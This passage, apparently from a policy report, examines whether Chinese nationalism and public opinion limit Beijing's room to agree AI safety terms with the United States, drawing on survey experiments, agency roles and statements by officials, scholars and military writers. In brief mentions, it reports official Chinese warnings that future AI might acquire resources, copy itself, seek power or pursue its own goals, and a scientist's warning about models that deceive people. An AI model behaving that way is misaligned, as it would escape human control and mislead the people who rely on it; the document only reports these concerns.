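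Nationalism may not have been rising when China's foreign policy became more assertive. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined surveys going back to 1998 and found that most measures of nationalism had declined since about 2009. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* uses his work to question the common claim that popular pressure forced leaders to look tough. Weiss suggests that her own results could be consistent with his, because young people may be no more nationalist in how they see their identity but still prefer a harder foreign policy.

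Officials have good reasons to exaggerate the pressure. Appearing to have little room to compromise helps them bargain, and Mattis identifies three other benefits. Exaggerating the pressure makes the government look reasonable compared with its own citizens. It gives foreigners a reason to want the party to survive, because whoever replaced it might be more aggressive. It also lets officials ask foreign governments for softer policies, or for information, to help them restrain the nationalists. Officials used to make the same appeal by warning of hardliners inside the party, but angry netizens are more convincing because foreigners can see them for themselves. Mattis accepts that some officials may sincerely feel the pressure, so his argument justifies caution about their claims but doesn't prove deception.

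Weiss gives the best account of why the concern may be real. She thinks leaders most fear a cascade, in which a few outspoken critics encourage many silent people to join them until criticism becomes protest against the party. Because leaders find it hard to predict which complaint will spread, they may react to an online outburst even if they know that most citizens do not share its demands.

The evidence for this fear is indirect. Weiss suggests that it may help explain why leaders limit publicity during dangerous incidents. Beijing's silence about the deaths on the Indian border in 2020 fits this idea, but Chubb attributes it to Beijing's recognition of how strong nationalist feeling was in India. Weiss also observes that Beijing has so far resisted its citizens' most hawkish demands. It often satisfies the public with what she calls "bluster", tough but vague talk without military action,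 as when it declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea in 2013. This shows that leaders can decline to escalate, but it doesn't show that they can openly accept a limit on China's power.

Chubb recommends asking officials who cite public opinion which concession Xi Jinping would make if he were free to. Chubb also suggests asking why the party doesn't use its propaganda system to change people's minds if nationalism prevents a useful compromise. An American negotiator could ask the same questions about a testing rule or an inspection clause.

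### Online discussion of AI rivalry

None of these studies sampled online discussion of AI. They concern islands, borders, missile defence and American forces, so they do not show what netizens think about chip export controls, military AI or the dialogue with the United States agreed in September 2026. A few striking posts from Weibo, the question-and-answer site Zhihu or the video platform Bilibili would not show this either, whether they attacked or welcomed an agreement.

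A systematic study would have to collect posts before censors could remove them, then check later which were gone. Researchers would need to count people as well as posts, and separate official and commercial media accounts from ordinary users. They could then survey the platform's users, including those who never post, to see how far the discussion differed from what users think.

What people can safely say online probably depends on the subject, as it does in surveys. Condemning American chip controls repeats the government's position, while calling the AI dialogue a surrender contradicts it. Commenters could therefore appear hawkish about chips and cooperative about the dialogue without having changed their minds about either.

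## Does compromise with a foreign power cost Chinese leaders public approval?

Angry posts on Weibo show that some people object to a compromise, but not how much support the leadership would lose by making one. Political scientists have tried to measure such losses in survey experiments since 2014. Much of their work concerns audience costs, the penalty leaders face for going back on a public threat or promise. Audience costs apply to only some compromises, because leaders can accept a limit on AI without having vowed to refuse it.

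### How researchers measure an audience cost

An audience cost is the extra disapproval leaders face for making a threat or promise in a foreign crisis and then dropping it, compared with staying out. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the same story, one in which the leaders stay out and another in which they drop a threat or promise, and then ask everyone to rate the government's conduct.

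Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, used this method in three online surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in total. In May 2015, 2,114 of them read about a war that had caused a humanitarian crisis. The United Nations had resolved to send peacekeepers, and China had to decide whether to take part. One group read that China stayed out, and another that it promised peacekeepers and sent them. The other two groups read that China broke its promise, in one case by never sending the peacekeepers and in the other by withdrawing them midway. All four groups read that the mission failed.

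Of the 1,057 people who read about a broken promise, 264 disapproved of the government's conduct, or 25%. Among the 527 who read that China stayed out, about 16.3% disapproved. The audience cost is the difference:

25.0 − 16.3 = 8.7 percentage points

With groups of this size, the margin of error is about four points, so the loss of approval could be anywhere from 5 to 13 points.

People who read that China kept its promise were no more likely to disapprove than those who read that it stayed out, even though the mission failed. Respondents seem to have objected to China breaking its promise rather than making one. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing public reaction to an international commitment that China honoured. But peacekeeping sends Chinese personnel abroad, whereas AI inspections could bring foreigners into Chinese data centres, which many people might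 consider a much bigger concession.

Li and Chen asked people why they disapproved of a broken promise. Of the 256 who gave a usable answer, 62% mentioned damage to China's international reputation. Another 19% said the mission's failure would harm China's security or economy, and 13% thought China had a duty to help.

### Explicit threats and bluster

In their first two surveys, in February and October 2014, Li and Chen tested how 3,261 people reacted to empty threats. They borrowed a scenario from an American experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, in which one country invades its neighbour. China either stayed out or threatened the invader and then backed down. Disapproval was 12 points higher after an empty verbal threat than when China stayed out. Li and Chen's overall results imply that it rose from about 33% to about 45%.

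| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 points | 16 points |
| Displayed force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 points | 32 points |

In the United States, leaders who backed down lost more approval the further the crisis had escalated. The Chinese results show no such increase, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public partly forgives a retreat if the government has shown its strength first.

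No group in the threat experiments read that China carried out its threat, a flaw the peacekeeping experiment avoids. Someone who dislikes Chinese involvement in other countries' wars might disapprove of the threat itself, whether or not the government kept its word. Li and Chen wrote the peacekeeping scenario because they also doubted that an American scenario suited a country whose official policy is not to intervene abroad.

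Online panels may understate how much public approval leaders lose by compromising. Across all the scenarios in which China backed down, disapproval rose by 14 points among people aged 30 and over but by only 4.9 among younger people, whom these panels over-represent. It rose by 11 points among people outside the Communist Party and by 6.3 among members, though that gap could be due to chance.

*Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments with Chinese citizens on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented scenario, and the other reminded people of selected recent events. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but vague threats won approval even when the government didn't act on them. Weiss's view that Beijing can satisfy the public with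 "bluster" is based on these findings.

Chinese leaders can control how much approval they risk by choosing what they say in public before a compromise. If a spokesman declared that no foreign inspector would ever enter a Chinese data centre, accepting an inspection clause later would look like a retreat. If he said only that China would firmly defend its technological sovereignty, the government could accept remote monitoring and claim to have defended it. To judge whether public opinion has narrowed China's options, negotiators should check which kind of statement officials have made.

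### How leaders can defend a concession

Leaders who have taken a firm position can still explain why they changed it. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) tested several explanations in a 2015 survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They compared approval of a leader who only made concessions with approval of one who also gave a justification or faced American threats. The table shows the results they report, except for the last column, which is an inference about AI.

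| What accompanied the concession | Approval compared with the baseline | Possible counterpart in AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| A pledge to use economic sanctions instead of force | Higher | Accepting limits on military AI while keeping economic countermeasures |
| An appeal to China's peaceful identity | Higher | Presenting limits as proof that China develops AI for peaceful ends |
| The cost of conflict to China's development | Higher | Arguing that an AI arms race would drain money from the economy |
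| United Nations mediation | Higher | Joining an agreement negotiated at the United Nations |
| American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks | Signing under the threat of new American sanctions |

Chinese leaders may find it harder to defend a compromise on AI as good for economic development. Avoiding a war helps the economy, but a limit on AI could slow an industry that many Chinese citizens expect to benefit them. Leaders could make the argument more easily if the other side relaxed its chip export controls in return.

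Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American threats could constrain them further. Without the threats, a leader could present the same concession as China's own choice.

Weiss and Dafoe found two other messages that raised approval. One justified restraint now by pointing to future success, and the other recalled a shared history of injustice by foreign powers. A leader could use the promise of future success to defend a temporary limit on AI, saying that China would be stronger when the limit expired. Recalling past injustice to defend foreign inspections would be riskier, because people might see the inspections as another example of it.

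The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarises a later experiment by Quek and John Koo, conducted during the trade war, in which the Chinese government presented a retreat to its public as a victory. Some versions of this message persuaded people that China had won and reduced the loss of approval from backing down. However, the message could fail if the American government also claimed victory to its own public, even when the United States had backed down. An AI agreement would probably tempt both governments to claim victory, and Chinese citizens would hear at least some of what the American government said.

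Another of Quek's studies found that the opposing state could reduce the public approval a leader loses by backing down if it made a counterthreat, offered reassurance or appealed to shared norms. The result for counterthreats seems inconsistent with the China–Japan experiment, in which American threats reduced approval, so reassurance seems the safer choice for an American negotiator.

Officials can also try to reduce general hostility toward the other country. In *Managing Nationalism*, Quek and Chan (2025) used national survey experiments about Japan to test the methods China's government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. These methods made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they didn't always change how people felt about it. That might be enough for an AI agreement, since citizens can dislike the United States and still accept a channel for communicating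 with it about AI incidents.

The methods worked less well on highly patriotic people, unless it was obvious to them that the government was trying to persuade them. Quek and Chan's result suggests that leaders who want support for an AI agreement might do better to endorse it openly than to rely on favourable news coverage.

These experiments may still underestimate how much approval a leader would lose by making a real concession. *To war or not to war*, a study of the dispute between Japan and China over the Senkaku Islands, notes that the earlier experiments mostly concerned escalation in territorial disputes. None described the territory as having changed hands, so respondents judged a leader who backed away from a fight, not one who lost something China already had. An AI agreement with verified limits would require China to give up something concrete, such as the freedom to train a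 certain kind of model.

### Reputation and economic loss in the trade war

China's trade war with the United States resembles a dispute over technology more than a fight over islands does, because standing firm had an obvious economic cost. Yue surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in two waves, in August 2018 and January 2019. He randomly assigned them different hypothetical outcomes of the bargaining, based on what the two governments had actually done, and asked whether they approved of the Chinese government's performance.

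Standing firm raised approval among people who thought it improved China's reputation for resolve, meaning its willingness to hold out under pressure, but lowered approval among those who thought it had damaged the economy. In the first wave, economic losses affected approval less than a fifth as much as reputation did, but this rose to about half as much after the trade war had fully escalated. Among doves, who viewed the United States more positively, the two mattered almost equally.

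In a hypothetical case, standing firm improves the government's reputation, which raises its approval by 10 points. If the resulting economic losses lower approval by a fifth as much, the net gain is eight points. The gain falls to five points if the losses have half the effect of reputation, and to zero if the two effects are equal. This calculation requires separating the two effects, which is difficult because people who already approve of the government may also be more likely to think that its reputation has improved.

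Yue also analysed more than 500,000 Weibo posts about the trade war. As the trade war escalated, discussion moved from China's firm stance towards economic problems and the prospects for a settlement. The posts differed considerably from official messages, which suggests that the state didn't fully control the conversation.

If opinion about AI followed the same pattern, the public would tolerate a compromise more readily once rivalry had caused economic losses. Exporters and their workers soon notice the losses from tariffs. But an AI race could appear to make China richer until an accident happened, so people might see little reason to compromise before then.

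### Does American pressure reduce support for cooperation?

Many Chinese citizens respond to American trade barriers by wanting China to raise its own. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three online experiments with about 3,000 people each. Participants rated whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more open trade. Before answering, some read a short reminder that the United States had raised its barriers.

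In April 2019, when trade talks seemed to be going well, the average score without a reminder was 6.6. The reminder lowered it by about two-thirds of a point and raised the share who wanted more protection from 13% to 26%. By the second survey, in July and August 2019, President Trump had raised tariffs again and restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei. The average without a reminder was about two points lower than in April, and the reminder reduced support for open trade by another 0.7 points. In the spring of 2021, under President Biden, the reminder reduced it by 0.9 points.

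The first two surveys also asked about technology, and Steinberg and Tan found much the same pattern. People who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour cooperation with foreign companies. This is the closest evidence here to AI, and it suggests that chip export controls could make Chinese citizens less willing to cooperate. But the question was about innovation and business, and someone who wanted China to develop its own chips might still want the two governments to warn each other about AI accidents.

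American pressure could also damage China's cooperation with other countries. Steinberg and Tan estimated that the wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the fall in support for open trade. They attribute much of the rest to generalised reciprocity, in which people treated badly by one party become less cooperative with everyone. If this applies to AI, resentment of American controls could reduce support for multilateral agreements as well as bilateral ones. Failure to agree with the United States might then make it harder for China to sign agreements with others.

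Mentioning international rules softened the reaction a little. In the second experiment, support for open trade was 0.4 points higher among people who also read that retaliation would break World Trade Organization rules, which reversed more than half of the drop caused by the reminder. In the first experiment, telling people about China's membership of the organisation raised support by about a quarter of a point but did not clearly reduce the effect of the reminder about American barriers.

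None of these figures measures approval of leaders. Someone may want higher tariffs without thinking less of a leader who lowers them. National dignity was the main reason people gave in the Tsinghua survey for supporting trade countermeasures, so if leaders made a deal that looked like an exchange between equals, it might lower their approval less than the fall in support for trade suggests.

In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) distinguish balanced reciprocity from "semi-reciprocity", in which a country gives back visibly less than it received, and "super-reciprocity", in which it gives back more. Their experiments show that both the form and the order of these exchanges affect how far leaders can reduce tension without losing public support. The two sides in an AI negotiation might therefore need to agree on who moves first as well as on the final terms.

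### Could an agreement raise approval?

An AI safety agreement could also help Chinese leaders at home, by letting them claim that China was helping to write the world's rules for AI. In *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* (2021), Tan, Steinberg and McDowell tested whether international leadership increases satisfaction with the central government. They used three Chinese projects as examples: the Belt and Road Initiative, which builds infrastructure abroad; the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB); and the donation of COVID-19 vaccines.

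For each project, participants read facts that made it look successful, facts that made it look like a failure, or neither. For example, some learned that 152 countries had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, while others learned that prominent countries had stayed out or cancelled projects. Participants then rated their satisfaction with the central government from 0 to 10.

| Project and date | Average satisfaction with neither set of facts | Effect of facts about success | Effect of facts about failure |
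|---|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road, April 2019 | 8.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| AIIB, July 2019 | 7.69 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Vaccine aid, April 2021 | 8.50 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

Facts about failure reduced satisfaction slightly in all three experiments, though the effect was only marginally significant for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Facts about success had no measurable effect, although Tan and colleagues still argue that leaders can gain support from international success. They suggest that success may have added little because people were already satisfied and had heard similar good news from state media.

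Reading about failure seems to have reduced people's satisfaction with the government by making them less proud of their country. Worries about the economy explained little of the effect. A Chinese proposal for AI rules that major countries ignored might therefore be slightly embarrassing at home. That risk gives leaders some reason to make concessions that would attract other countries, and to avoid publicising a proposal until they know that others will join.

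Confrontation doesn't reliably raise approval either. Yue compared surveys from before and after the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands and the outbreak of the trade war. Both conflicts moderately increased hostility to the other country but left support for the political system unchanged. So a leader who settled a dispute would not lose a large and dependable source of popularity.

### What the experiments leave out

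Participants in an experiment read the full scenario, including the part a government would most like to hide. In a real negotiation, most Chinese citizens would not know which positions their diplomats had taken or dropped. If China privately refused inspections and later accepted them, people could not punish the change unless someone revealed it. Audience costs therefore apply mainly to positions that China has taken in public.

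Even people who hear about a retreat may not act on it. In February 2014, Li and Chen asked those who disapproved how they would express their disapproval. About 52% said they would forward relevant posts online, 23% would write their own comments and 24% would do nothing. But the question offered only four choices, two of which were online activities. The 2015 survey asked all participants what they would do if dissatisfied with foreign policy, and let them answer in their own words. In that survey, 40% said they would do nothing, 17% would complain on social media and 11% would complain to the government.

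Only 2% of that sample mentioned protest, as did 4% of those who had disapproved of the government in the peacekeeping scenario. These low figures are not entirely reassuring for a government that fears a cascade of criticism, and some people may have been afraid to tell a survey company that they would protest. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) describes protest as a way for leaders to show foreigners their vulnerability at home.

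That caution could also affect the measured drop in approval. If people hid their disapproval equally in every group, the difference between groups would stay about the same. But if more people hid it when the government had embarrassed itself, the experiment would understate the drop. Still, almost 41% of participants in the 2014 experiments openly disapproved of the government's conduct.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether what people say affects what leaders decide. Xi Jinping has said that public support concerns the party's "survival or extinction", and in 2018 the Ministry of Commerce invited the public to comment on how China should respond to American tariff threats. The leadership then retaliated and said the public was on its side, according to Steinberg and Tan. The government may have been responding to its citizens, or citing them to support a decision it had already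 made. Li and Chen acknowledge that their experiments don't show how leaders perceive public disapproval or react to it.

Chinese leaders could probably accept a rise of 9 or 12 points in disapproval for an agreement they badly wanted, as long as it didn't lead to organised opposition. A rise that large would worry an American president before an election, but Chinese leaders don't face one, and they can explain their decision through media they control.

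### Why a public promise is harder to break

Public disapproval of leaders who back down could also help an AI agreement last, by discouraging them from breaking it. In the peacekeeping experiment, disapproval rose by 7.3 points when China never sent the peacekeepers it had promised and by 10 points when it withdrew them midway. Of those who answered a question about national reputation at the end of that survey, 78% said reputation was very important and countries must honour their commitments, 17% said it depended on the situation, and 5% put national interests above everything else.

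The University of Hong Kong page also describes Quek's work on leaders who enter a conflict after promising not to fight. They lose approval for being inconsistent, and they also lose the credit that the peaceful promise had earned them. Leaders who broke a promise not to put AI in control of nuclear weapons could lose approval in a similar way. The political scientist Makito Takei explains that peaceful commitments can be more credible when other governments know that breaking them would damage a state's reputation abroad. He tested this in the United States, using a scenario about military build-ups by China and Japan.

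How much public approval Chinese leaders lost by breaking a promise would depend on whether people found out. Censors could block a foreign accusation, and officials could say the other side had cheated first. Some of Li and Chen's respondents would probably accept that excuse, including one who favoured answering broken promises "a tooth for a tooth".

Chinese leaders can therefore change their position during secret talks without losing approval, but if the final promise is also secret, they can break it without losing approval too. An agreement negotiated in private and then announced on national television would give them room to compromise and some reason to keep their word.

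## Who decides China's position on AI agreements, and what do they think?

Public disapproval can change an AI agreement only if it reaches the people who approve the text. China doesn't publish how it decides its negotiating positions, so outsiders piece the process together from official documents, delegation lists and conversations with participants. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* mapped the Chinese bodies that might join it. Sheehan specializes in Chinese AI policy, but he calls parts of his account informed speculation.

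### Who takes part in the decision?

Ministries write the rules and conduct most of the diplomacy, but Sheehan says the Communist Party holds real power and directs the ministries through reporting lines and internal party committees. Senior leaders also run party commissions that set the direction in fields such as foreign affairs, cyberspace and science. The last column of the table is inferred from each body's known work.

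| Body | Known work | Likely part in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership and its commissions | Give political direction and approve major policies | Make the final decision, above all on limits and inspections |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Led the Chinese side in AI talks with the United States in 2024 | Negotiate the text |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and leads the programme to spread AI through it | Settle disputes between ministries and protect growth |
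| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet and writes most binding AI rules | Run any agreed tests |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on science and funds major projects | Judge what a limit would cost Chinese research |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees industrial uses of AI and their standards | Turn agreed standards into technical requirements |
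| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence and helps test for cyber weaknesses | Judge whether inspections would help foreign spies |
| Central Military Commission | Commands the armed forces, with Xi as chairman | Accept or resist limits on military AI |

The NDRC's role is the least certain. Sheehan reports that the leadership asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States, but Beijing never announced this. He has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a cross-ministry working group, but could not confirm it. The public evidence for this role is that the NDRC has been the second-listed signatory on key regulations since mid-2023.

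Influence also shifts between agencies. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work that followed China's 2017 national AI plan, while the CAC had only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The CAC now writes the binding rules. It is close to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a party commission that Xi used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC is also likely to run any tests required by an AI agreement, and because it polices online content, it would be among the first to know if the agreement provoked anger on Weibo.

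The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation to the 2024 talks. The Chinese announcement also listed the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. It listed no military body, so a limit on military AI would have needed consent from people who were not at the talks. The Foreign Ministry has since made its arms control department responsible for coordinating AI affairs, and Sheehan expects that department to run the talks if the ministry leads again.

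Economic officials may matter more this time. The American side seems to have put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge, and his usual counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic relations with the United States. If He Lifeng led for China, the two sides could more easily trade an AI clause for looser chip controls.

According to Sheehan, the Chinese officials best placed to deal with Americans often hold little power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. Foreign negotiators should therefore be careful about relying on a diplomat's enthusiasm, since that diplomat may be unable to get the agreement of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), let alone the army.

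Sheehan describes one case, China's decision on whether to create an AI safety institute. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. Foreign contacts told China that it would need an institute to be considered for an invitation, and leading Chinese AI experts urged the government to create one. Agencies competed to own it. The government eventually chose a looser association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and launched it at the Paris AI summit in 2025. In Sheehan's account, which relies partly on what people told him, the pressure came from scientists, rival agencies and the fear of exclusion, and he does not mention the public.

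Citizens have played a larger part in domestic AI rules. A Carnegie Endowment series traced China's regulations on algorithms and generated content to academics, officials and journalists. In 2020, for instance, a magazine reported that dispatch algorithms were pushing delivery drivers to ride dangerously fast. The report caused an outcry, and the 2021 rules required platforms to protect such workers. Drivers and their customers could see that problem every day, whereas few people would notice a clause about testing models.

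### What can ratification block?

A 1990 law sets out how China concludes treaties. After signature, the responsible ministry sends the text to the State Council, China's cabinet, which submits it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee decides whether to ratify the treaty, and the president ratifies it in line with that decision. The law requires this process for political treaties, border treaties, extradition agreements, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and agreements that the parties have agreed to ratify.

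A joint declaration or an incident channel would therefore probably not need a vote, but verified limits might well need one, especially if they gave foreigners access to data or sites that Chinese secrecy law protects.

The committee follows the party leadership, so its vote is useful to the leadership mainly as a way to delay. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and had still not ratified it more than 25 years later, most likely because the leadership did not want to be bound by it. If the government had second thoughts about an AI treaty, it could leave that unratified too. It could also tell other countries that its legislature needed more time. This would be harder to disprove than a claim about angry citizens, but other countries would learn no more from it.

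Agencies could do more than legislators to block an agreement. If the security ministry refused to let inspectors near a data centre, or the army refused to declare its systems, an agreement could fail before signature or be signed but not carried out. This is inferred from what the agencies control, since no outsider has seen such a dispute over an AI agreement.

### What do leaders say about AI risk?

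Chinese leaders have publicly warned about AI for several years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the party's science and technology commission, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must keep the ability to "press the stop button". Xi agreed with President Biden in November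 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of what leaders say. They are also general. Zhang wanted evaluation throughout an AI system's life but did not say who should do it, and none of the quoted officials offered to let foreigners check anything. The statements are good evidence that a Chinese leader can safely endorse AI safety in public, but much weaker evidence of China's position on verified limits.

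Official language about danger has since become more specific. A framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to NDTV's *Explained*. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In November an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some may read it as the journal's own opinion.

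A few days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says Xinhua reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Beijing may have wanted a vaguer version for its public or its army. Bessent may also have overstated what the two leaders had agreed.

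Security officials worry about a different danger. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that adversaries' abuse of AI could directly threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes his chief concern as "hostile forces" that use fake images, generated text and bots to spread rumours and divide society. Chen also worried that foreign intelligence agencies would use AI to collect state and commercial secrets. An official with these fears could support an incident channel, because it might warn China of an attack, but would probably see foreign inspectors as another way for secrets to leave the country.

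Leaders who share Chen's fear that foreigners can use AI to manufacture public anger in China have a reason to doubt that an online outburst is genuine, and another reason to suppress it.

Chinese officials are even warier when Americans propose restraint. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, the *Global Times* wrote of a Cold War playbook, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that *China Daily* also objected that a global framework without China was not really global. That is partly a complaint about being left out, which an agreement that China helped to write would address. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security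 assessments and outside testing, and, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

### What would scholars and security institutes accept?

Scholars who advise the government can discuss possible terms more freely than ministers can. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, which runs the annual opinion survey, has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Its researchers set out their views in a collection of essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

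Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, worries most about AI in cyber attacks and biological research. She also fears that a government will mistake a malfunction in another country's system for a deliberate attack. She recommends communication channels for major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. These recommendations fall within the first three levels of commitment, from declarations to testing rules.

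Her colleague Sun Chenghao is more cautious about weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes building on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and later extending it to other strategic systems. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Instead, he would break decisions about nuclear weapons into steps, identify the risk at each one and look for red lines both sides could accept. For now, he advises against rushing into substantive military talks.

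Sun's reasons are the secrecy of nuclear forces, the difficulty of verification and a lack of trust. Neither he nor Xiao mentions Chinese public opinion as an obstacle. The only domestic politics Xiao discusses is Washington's. She thinks treating China purely as a rival wins agreement there but leaves less room to cooperate. If Chinese nationalism were the main barrier, one might expect scholars who want an agreement to say so, as Chinese academics did about other disputes a decade ago. But Sun and Xiao may avoid the subject because it would embarrass the government, and essays published in English for American readers are likely to be diplomatic.

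Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security. In September 2026, he proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks without sharing model parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Officials could then agree on what counts as a loss of control and report an incident in words the other side understood.

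Agreeing on shared terms is difficult. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams have produced three reports on AI terminology. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University notes that China's strategic documents do not use the term "artificial general intelligence", so an American draft about superintelligence might have no obvious counterpart in Chinese policy.

Liu's idea would make an incident channel more useful and could be a first step toward common tests, but it would not let either side check the other's claims. It is one scholar's proposal, not a government position. Still, its limits fit Chen and Sun's fears, since it would have the two sides share definitions but not technical secrets.

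### Scientists and companies

Some of China's best-known scientists go further than its officials in warning about the dangers of AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, has warned of "existential risks" and of models that deceive people. MIRI lists both among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. This gives them a platform, though Sheehan doubts whether the association has any power beyond that of its member organisations.

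Company leaders sound less worried. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The author has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. An executive who doesn't expect superintelligence will see a limit on it as a burden with no benefit. Chinese companies also rely heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so they would have a strong commercial reason to oppose any agreement that restricted such releases.

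### What do Chinese military writers say?

Officers and defence engineers write about AI mainly as an opportunity China must not miss. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyses 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain the words for "intelligent" and "military". Most of the writers worked at military institutes, universities and companies.

The articles treat the United States as both rival and model. Interest surged in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced a strategy to keep its technological lead and AlphaGo, a program from an American-owned company, beat a champion at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in this kind of warfare might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few writers to urge caution, arguing that hasty adoption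 would bring confusion and disorder to the armed forces.

Selecting articles by title probably favoured enthusiasts, since someone who doubts the value of military AI has less reason to write about it. The sample also leaves out secret documents and ends in 2022, before the recent advances in AI. Qi Haotian, who writes on military AI in the Tsinghua collection, gives the risks as much space as the benefits. He fears that AI could make a crisis move too fast for commanders to control, and that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". But he too expects neither side to give up an advantage on its own initiative.

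If officers still believe that China is behind, they would see a freeze as a way to make the American lead permanent. They might accept an equal ceiling that required the United States to cut back more. Either way, their position would depend on the military balance, not public opinion.

### Are elite students a guide to future leaders?

Many senior officials studied at Tsinghua or Peking University, so a survey of students there may give some indication of elite opinion. Corvino and Li collected 1,028 valid responses in April 2024, about half from each university. They recruited participants through "Treehole" forums, which only current students can enter, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each.

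| Statement or question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| Would you support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems? | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| Worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |

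The 60.7% is the result people quote, usually as support for cooperation. But a student who thought AI would be unsafe whether or not the two countries cooperated would also have disagreed with the first statement. The result also doesn't show what students think China should concede to get cooperation. More students opposed a pause than supported one, which is more informative because a pause is an actual limit.

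Corvino and Li warn that the questions on regulation and cooperation were political and that the answers matched the government's preferences. Students also had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made them careful about their answers. Those who use a campus forum and answer surveys for a few yuan may also differ from their classmates.

Even a perfect sample of students would be weak evidence of what decision-makers think. Most of them will never work on foreign policy, and those who do will spend decades in institutions that select and train them before they reach senior posts. By then, AI and relations with the United States will have changed. China's present leaders grew up in a much poorer country, read intelligence that students never see and would take the blame for a bad agreement. The well-off respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment are no better a guide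 to leaders' views.

### How do leaders find out what the public thinks?

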